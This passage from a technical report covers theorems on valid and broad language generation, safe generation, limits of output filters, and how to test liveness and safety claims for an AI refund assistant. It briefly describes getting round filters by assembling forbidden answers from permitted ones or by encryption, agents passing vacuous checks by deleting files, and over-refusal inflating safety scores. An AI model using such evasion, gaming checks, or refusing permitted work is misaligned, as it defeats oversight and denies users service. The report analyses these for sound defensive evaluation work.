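In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) consider the set of all strings a trained generator can output. The generator is valid if this set contains only new strings from $K$, and it has full breadth if the set contains every new string from $K$. They prove that no generator can eventually achieve both for a list on which naming $K$ is impossible, provided an algorithm can decide which strings the generator can output. Models that write one token at a time meet this condition.

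The number example shows where the conflict comes from. The opponent first reveals numbers from $B_1$. If the generator never settles on exactly the unseen part of $B_1$, it fails for the target $B_1$. Once it settles, the opponent picks a $k$ larger than any number so far, reveals everything up to $k$, and continues with $B_k$ until the generator settles on the unseen part of $B_k$. If this repeats forever, the opponent reveals every number, so the target is $A$, but the generator has kept returning to sets that leave out most of $A$.

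Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then removed the condition on the generator and proved that full breadth is possible exactly when naming $K$ is possible. By a theorem of Dana Angluin, this requires every language $L$ on the list to have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from $L$ that is not contained in any language on the list that lies strictly inside $L$. In the example, $A$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is contained in some $B_k$.

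The table compares this requirement with weaker ones. Each generator must also become valid eventually.

| Required coverage | What the generator may leave out | Which lists allow it |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost everything | every countable list |
| Full breadth | nothing | those where every language has a tell-tale |
| Approximate breadth | finitely many strings | those that meet a weaker tell-tale condition |
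| Approximate breadth from a generator that stops changing | finitely many strings | the same as for full breadth |
| Half of a ranked list | about half, in the long run | every countable list |
| Half of every large region | about half of each region | only some |

A different set of languages shows the advantage of approximate breadth. The target is either all positive whole numbers or all of them except one. A generator can allow itself every unseen number except the smallest. If the target lacks 5, the generator correctly excludes 5 once 1 to 4 have appeared. If the target includes every number, the generator always omits one valid number, but which one keeps changing. A generator that eventually stopped changing couldn't do this, which is why the fourth row is as demanding as the second. Even approximate breadth is impossible for the full list of languages that finite automata recognise.

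The last two rows measure the share of $K$ that the generator outputs over time. If the strings are ranked, for example by importance, one generator can always output half of $K$ in the long run. No generator can guarantee more in general, because the opponent can reveal the other strings first.

A generator can cover half of a language overall and still neglect one topic, so Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best local share ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list, and a single generator achieves the best share for every target. In the number example, the best share is one half. The generator can make riskier guesses whenever the revealed numbers rule out the current $B_k$, because this happens only finitely often if some $B_k$ is the target.

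When strings have two or more coordinates, such as topic and style, the best generator for one target may have to do worse on another, so a designer must choose which targets to favour. Local coverage can fall to zero even when the target is known, because some huge regions contain very few valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also study a version that leaves out these regions.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and full breadth conflict even when the examples are random samples from $K$ rather than chosen by a hostile opponent. The conflict disappears for every countable list if the generator also sees labelled invalid examples. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) similarly reports that detecting whether a given generator produces invalid strings is impossible from valid examples alone but possible with labelled invalid ones.

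Developers use negative examples, such as answers that human raters rejected, so the theorem doesn't show that a deployed model must either make errors or lose variety. It also doesn't show that a particular useful answer is out of reach, because it concerns covering every valid string without any invalid ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a masked decoder whose designer has written the grammar, because the grammar specifies which texts are valid.

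### Avoiding a harmful part of the language

A valid string can still be harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) therefore adds a second unknown language $H$ of harmful strings, which may overlap with $K$. The opponent reveals strings from both languages and labels each with the language it comes from. A string labeled as coming from $K$ may later turn out to belong to $H$ too.

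From some step onwards, the generator must output new strings from $K \setminus H$ if that set is infinite. If the set is finite or empty, it must output only a special symbol, $\perp$, to signal that it has nothing safe to offer. A generator that always outputs $\perp$ therefore fails whenever infinitely many safe strings exist.

No generator can meet this requirement for every pair of lists. Suppose $K$ is $A$, all positive whole numbers, and $H$ is either $A$ or one of the $B_k$. The opponent first reveals $B_1$ as harmful. If the generator never outputs a number outside $B_1$, the opponent keeps $H = B_1$, and the generator fails because it outputs none of the infinitely many safe numbers. If it does output one, the opponent reveals more harmful numbers, moves on to a larger $B_k$ and waits again. If this continues forever, every number is harmful, so the generator should have settled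 on $\perp$, but it kept producing numbers.

This example simplifies the construction by Anastasopoulos and colleagues. Their proof holds even if the generator can always find out whether one language on the lists is contained in another, because the difficulty is that the generator doesn't know which languages the opponent picked. Even with complete descriptions of $K$ and $H$, no algorithm can decide in every case whether $K \setminus H$ is empty, for the same reason that no checker can decide every property of programs.

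Anastasopoulos and colleagues also claim that safe generation is at least as hard as naming an unknown language. The method in their proof uses a safe generator to work out which candidates lie inside which others, then guesses the smallest one that fits. This argument seems to have a gap. If the target is $A$ and the opponent reveals the numbers in $A$ slowly enough, then at every step some smaller $B_k$ on the list also fits, so the method never settles on $A$. The impossibility result above doesn't rely on this argument.

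Safe generation is possible in several cases:

- **Only finitely many strings in $K$ are harmful.** The opponent eventually reveals all of them, and the generator never repeats a revealed string.
- **Every possible choice of $K$ and $H$ leaves infinitely many safe strings.** The generator can then use the smallest plausible candidate for $K$ and the largest plausible candidate for $H$.
- **The generator can eventually name both languages and can test whether any safe strings remain.**

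The cautious strategy in the second case can fail elsewhere. If $H$ is really $B_3$ but might be $A$, the largest plausible candidate for $H$ is always $A$. The generator then outputs $\perp$ forever, even though most numbers are safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude informally that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task impossible. A narrow rule, such as a ban on strings containing the word "bomb", can be easy to follow.

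The impossibility result assumes an opponent who adapts to the generator and a generator that must handle every pair on the lists. It gives no error rate for a content filter with a written policy and ordinary users. The positive results don't guarantee that a deployed system is safe, because a generator that succeeds in the limit may output any finite number of harmful strings first. These results also don't bound the time or number of examples a generator needs. Anastasopoulos and colleagues report a finding by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (*Language Generation*, 2025) that even simple classes of formal languages may require more examples than any computable bound allows.

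### What a filter can't detect

A separate filter faces further limits because it has to judge text that another system writes or reads. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov and co-authors argue that judging outputs by their meaning is undecidable in general. A model can follow instructions to transform its output, so the meaning of a text may depend on a computation that the filter would have to work out. They also point out that an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. A filter that judges each answer separately can prevent this only by blocking some harmless answers.

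Like the undecidability results for programs, this result assumes that texts and computations can be arbitrarily long, so it doesn't show that a real filter must make mistakes. The point about combining answers doesn't depend on that assumption and applies to any filter that has no record of what the user has already received.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters with limited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it finds barriers to filtering a model's prompts and to filtering its answers. Encryption gives a rough idea of the difficulty. An encrypted message looks random without the key, so a filter that lacks the key can't tell whether the message is harmful.

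The paper concludes that developers can't achieve alignment by leaving judgement to filters outside the model. This applies to filters that treat the model as a black box. It doesn't directly cover a probe that reads the model's internal activity, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, or a model trained to refuse harmful requests itself. An impossibility result like this shows that hard cases can exist, but not how often users or attackers produce them.

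A filter can still be safe by blocking every text it can't interpret, but that could keep a programmer from getting help with compressed or encrypted data.

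## How can a claim of liveness be stated and tested?

A testable liveness claim specifies the requests it covers, the users entitled to make them, the outputs that count as success, a limit on steps or time, and the required probability of success. "The refund assistant is still useful" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these. The table shows a testable liveness claim beside its matching safety claim.

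| | Liveness claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | refund requests that meet the shop's policy, in the mix customers actually send | all requests, including attempted fraud |
| Users | customers who can prove their identity, with or without a mobile phone | everyone |
| Outcome | the right amount goes to the right account | no refund goes out before verification |
| Budget | 20 steps and ten minutes | every step of every session |
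| Required level | 95% of requests, overall and in each customer group | 100% of sessions |

Without a budget, an unfinished session would never count as a failure, because the refund might still come. If the claim didn't list the entitled users, a developer could raise the success rate by turning difficult customers away. The safety threshold can be 100% because the filter can block every early refund, but the liveness threshold has to be lower because no filter can keep a customer from leaving.

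The assistant has to meet the safety and liveness claims in the same sessions. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks each, in regulated workflows. The outcome was right in 582 of the 840 runs, but 466 of those 582 failed a check of how the agent reached that outcome. This left 14% of all runs passing both checks.

### What each kind of evidence proves

One successful run proves that a refund is reachable and nothing more. The next customer may still hit a dead end.

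A proof of dead-end freedom, such as one from a backward search, covers every prefix in the designer's mathematical model, but it can miss whatever the designer left out of that model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into rules for blocking tool calls and checks each rule for deadlocks. Two rules can each pass this check and still cause a deadlock together if one blocks the tool that the other requires.

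Because the liveness claim above includes a probability, it also needs evidence about frequency, from a sample or a calculation.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run | the output is reachable | every other run |
| Random sample | the failure rate is probably below some limit | other kinds of request |
| Calculated probability bounds | how likely success is for one prompt | other prompts and settings |
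| Proof of dead-end freedom | every permitted prefix can be completed | how often this happens, and anything missing from the model |

The table lists the evidence from least to most certain. The proof comes last, but it supports a weaker kind of claim than the two rows above it.

### How much a sample proves

Suppose a tester draws $n$ legitimate requests at random and the filter blocks none of them. If the true rate of wrongful blocks is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, it is 4.9%. The tester can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as $3/n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 trials as the exact minimum for a 1% limit.

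The same arithmetic works for claims that allow more failures. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of requests succeed, a tester needs 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, or 124 with two. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes it more likely that a good result is due to chance.

Kaur writes about harmful outputs, where samples are often less informative. A shop may accept a 1% rate of wrongful blocks, but nobody would accept a 1% rate of help with biological weapons. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials with no harmful output. A few hundred trials can therefore support a useful claim about over-blocking, but they provide almost no evidence about rare disasters.

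The limit applies only to the mix of requests the tester sampled. In an earlier example, biologists sent 1% of a service's requests and the filter blocked half of theirs. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of including none of those blocked requests. The tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of requests are blocked, even though biologists could hardly use the service. A sample of five requests from biologists would have a 97% chance of including at least one blocked request. This is why the claim above sets a level for each customer group.

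The trials also have to be independent. Ten wordings of the same question provide less evidence than ten separate questions, because a filter that blocks one wording will probably block the others.

A person or a model must also decide which blocks were wrongful. If a language model does this and misses a fifth of the wrongful blocks, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below 1.25% rather than below 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test that allows for such errors by first estimating the model's accuracy on cases with known answers.

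### Calculating the probability directly

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses search instead of sampling to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a language model's response to a single prompt passes a test. The test can be any deterministic program that accepts or rejects a complete response.

1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1. The bounds are 0 and 1.
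2. Pick the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If it is incomplete, run the language model once and replace the text with all its one-token extensions. If it is complete, apply the test.
4. Update the bounds and go back to step 2, until every unresolved text is less probable than a chosen limit or the computing budget runs out.

At every stage, the true probability $P$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{responses that passed}) \le P \le 1 - \Pr(\text{responses that failed}).$$

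The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved texts. It shrinks quickly at first because the search starts with the most probable texts. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search that expands one text at a time can resolve everything above the chosen limit with fewer runs of the language model.

In the worked example, a user asks for a command that shows all files in a directory, including hidden ones. The safety rule forbids deleting files, changing permissions and reading the password file. The last column of the table adds a test of usefulness.

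| Response | Probability | Obeys the rule | Shows hidden files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 30% | yes | yes |
| `ls` | 18% | yes | no |
| `echo ~` | 10% | yes | no |
| `rm -rf /home` | 9% | no | no |
| all unresolved texts | 33% | unknown | unknown |

The probability that a response obeys the rule is between 58% and 91%. An empty response, which is among the unresolved texts, would also obey it. The probability that a response is useful is between 30% and 63%. The method can therefore put a lower bound on the probability of a useful response, and one search can be used for both tests.

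Wadhwa and colleagues used it this way on school maths problems. The average probability of a correct formula was between 43.5% and 45.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 40.4% and 42.6% for Qwen3-30B. A method that gives only one bound can't support such comparisons. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, so their method can prove that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

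The main experiments covered five open models and 300 prompts per task, with instructions meant to provoke bad answers. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the response's chance of passing was certainly below 90%, and safe if it was certainly at least 90%. For toxic language, the search showed that 281 prompts were risky for Gemma 3 12B. With the same budget, random sampling showed that only 52 were risky, partly because it repeatedly drew the same responses.

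Proving a prompt safe was harder than proving it unsafe. For insecure code, the search classed between 19 and 59 of the 300 prompts as safe, depending on the model, and left 120 to 161 undecided. To prove a 90% chance of passing, it has to find passing responses that total 90% of the probability, whereas failing responses totaling just over 10% are enough to disprove it. Liveness claims need the harder kind of proof. A helpful letter to a customer can take millions of forms, each with a tiny probability, so the search would resolve very little.

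The responses in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, so the method suits short outputs, such as a command or the assistant's next tool call, better than whole conversations. It also requires the language model's token probabilities, and the reported bounds apply to one sampling setting. Wadhwa and colleagues count a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a test of usefulness has to reject responses that are cut off.

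### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A model checker is a program that tests whether every run of a mathematical model meets a requirement. A positive result can mislead when the requirement holds only *vacuously*. For example, as *LASA* (2025) explains, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system in which nobody ever sends a request.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes this as a major problem in practice. The usual way to detect it is to replace part of the requirement with "true" or "false" and run the checker again. The refund rule, for example, is

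$$\text{always}\ (\text{pay} \Rightarrow \text{verified}).$$

Replacing "verified" with "false" in the refund rule gives the stricter requirement that the assistant never pays. If the system also meets this requirement, the refund rule holds vacuously, as it does under the over-strict filter from the beginning of this report. If it doesn't, the checker returns a run in which the assistant pays. Every run obeys the original rule, so this run also contains a verification before the payment. Such a run is an *interesting witness*. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, most model checkers don't produce such a witness when a requirement holds, so the designer has to ask for one.

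A liveness claim can also hold vacuously. "Every customer whom the assistant verifies gets a refund" is true if the filter blocks all verification. The claim should therefore start from the customer's request, which the filter doesn't control.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for vacuous checks in their own software, which decides whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 checks that passed when the thing they were meant to examine was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting a file. All 47 had already been through review. Another faulty check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for the citation formats in its reference list, so it missed an invented case cited in a format not on the list.

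### Tightening the filter on purpose

A set of liveness tests may pass because the filter is good or because the tests never reach the cases it blocks. To find out which, a developer can make the filter stricter, one change at a time, and see whether any test fails.

| Deliberate change | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Block all verification | any refund |
| Verify customers only by text message | a refund for a customer without a mobile phone |
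| Forbid a second look-up | a refund for a customer who first gives the wrong order number |
| Allow eight steps instead of 20 | a refund that covers several orders |
| Forbid a second payment attempt | a refund whose first payment fails |

If no test fails, either the tests have a gap or the restriction doesn't harm customers. For instance, a ban on a tenth look-up might never affect a legitimate refund. Someone who knows the work has to decide which is the case.

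This is a form of mutation testing, in which developers introduce faults to see whether their tests detect them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends mutation tests for agents' rules, along with tests that cover every rule and scenarios written by independent authors. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why the faults need to vary. After repairing their checks, they damaged finished work in 209 ways, and the checks caught every case. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks missed 23.3% of cases. A developer who has revised a test set until it catches the five changes in the table should therefore try others.

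### Testing every policy change

A new rule that fixes one failure may overturn decisions that the old policy got right, which *VEPA* (2026) calls regression. After each change, a developer should therefore rerun requests that succeeded before, as well as attacks that the filter stopped.

When a filter's decisions follow fixed rules, replaying recorded sessions is an easy way to do this. Yu and colleagues used it on a telephone company's policy, which required an agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Their program turned this requirement into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule was well formed, so it passed the deadlock check, but it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded sessions that had ended correctly.

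Replaying recordings can't show whether the agent would have found another way after a block. Which rules get flagged also depends on the threshold. Yu and colleagues set it at 90% of the calls to a tool, so they didn't flag a rule that refused five of six calls. The recordings contain only requests that customers made and the agent handled well, so the developer has to add the missing cases by hand.

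A fixed set of regression tests can't also serve as the random sample. Once developers have adjusted the filter until it passes the same 300 requests, passing them no longer shows that the rate of wrongful blocks is below 1%, so they need a fresh sample to test that.

### Reporting both errors

Yu and colleagues also report a case where a safety figure alone would be misleading. In tests with a workplace chat tool, one of their rules never blocked anything because it looked for information that the tool calls didn't contain. After they fixed the rule, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

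Refusals can also make a safety score look better. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often language models recommend software packages that don't exist. The share of requests that a model refused, or answered without usable code, ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning. Suppose two models with these rates each invent a package in 10% of their usable answers. Their error rates over all requests are then 9.9% and 6.8%, so the one that refuses more looks about a third safer. To avoid this distortion, the study also reports errors as a share of the packages mentioned, which refusals don't affect.

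*RefusalBench* (2026) combines two refusal rates for biology prompts into a single score:

$$J = \text{share of dual-use prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a $J$ of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. If we apply $J$ to the jailbreaks and harmless prompts in Unit 42's comparison, Platform 2 scores 0.90 and Platform 3 scores 0.80, although Platform 3 stopped more attacks. But $J$ gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits few services, and it treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even if a vaccine researcher sent the prompt. Publishing the two rates separately lets readers apply their own weights.

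A company's incentives can also favour over-blocking. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a second check to agree with the first can never let more bad work through and can only cause more good work to be rejected. A team whose managers count only incidents therefore has no reason to refuse another check, and its figures don't include customers who go without a refund. The company can correct this by holding the team to both the safety and the liveness claim, blocking a release that pushes refunds below 95% just as it would block one that issues an early refund.
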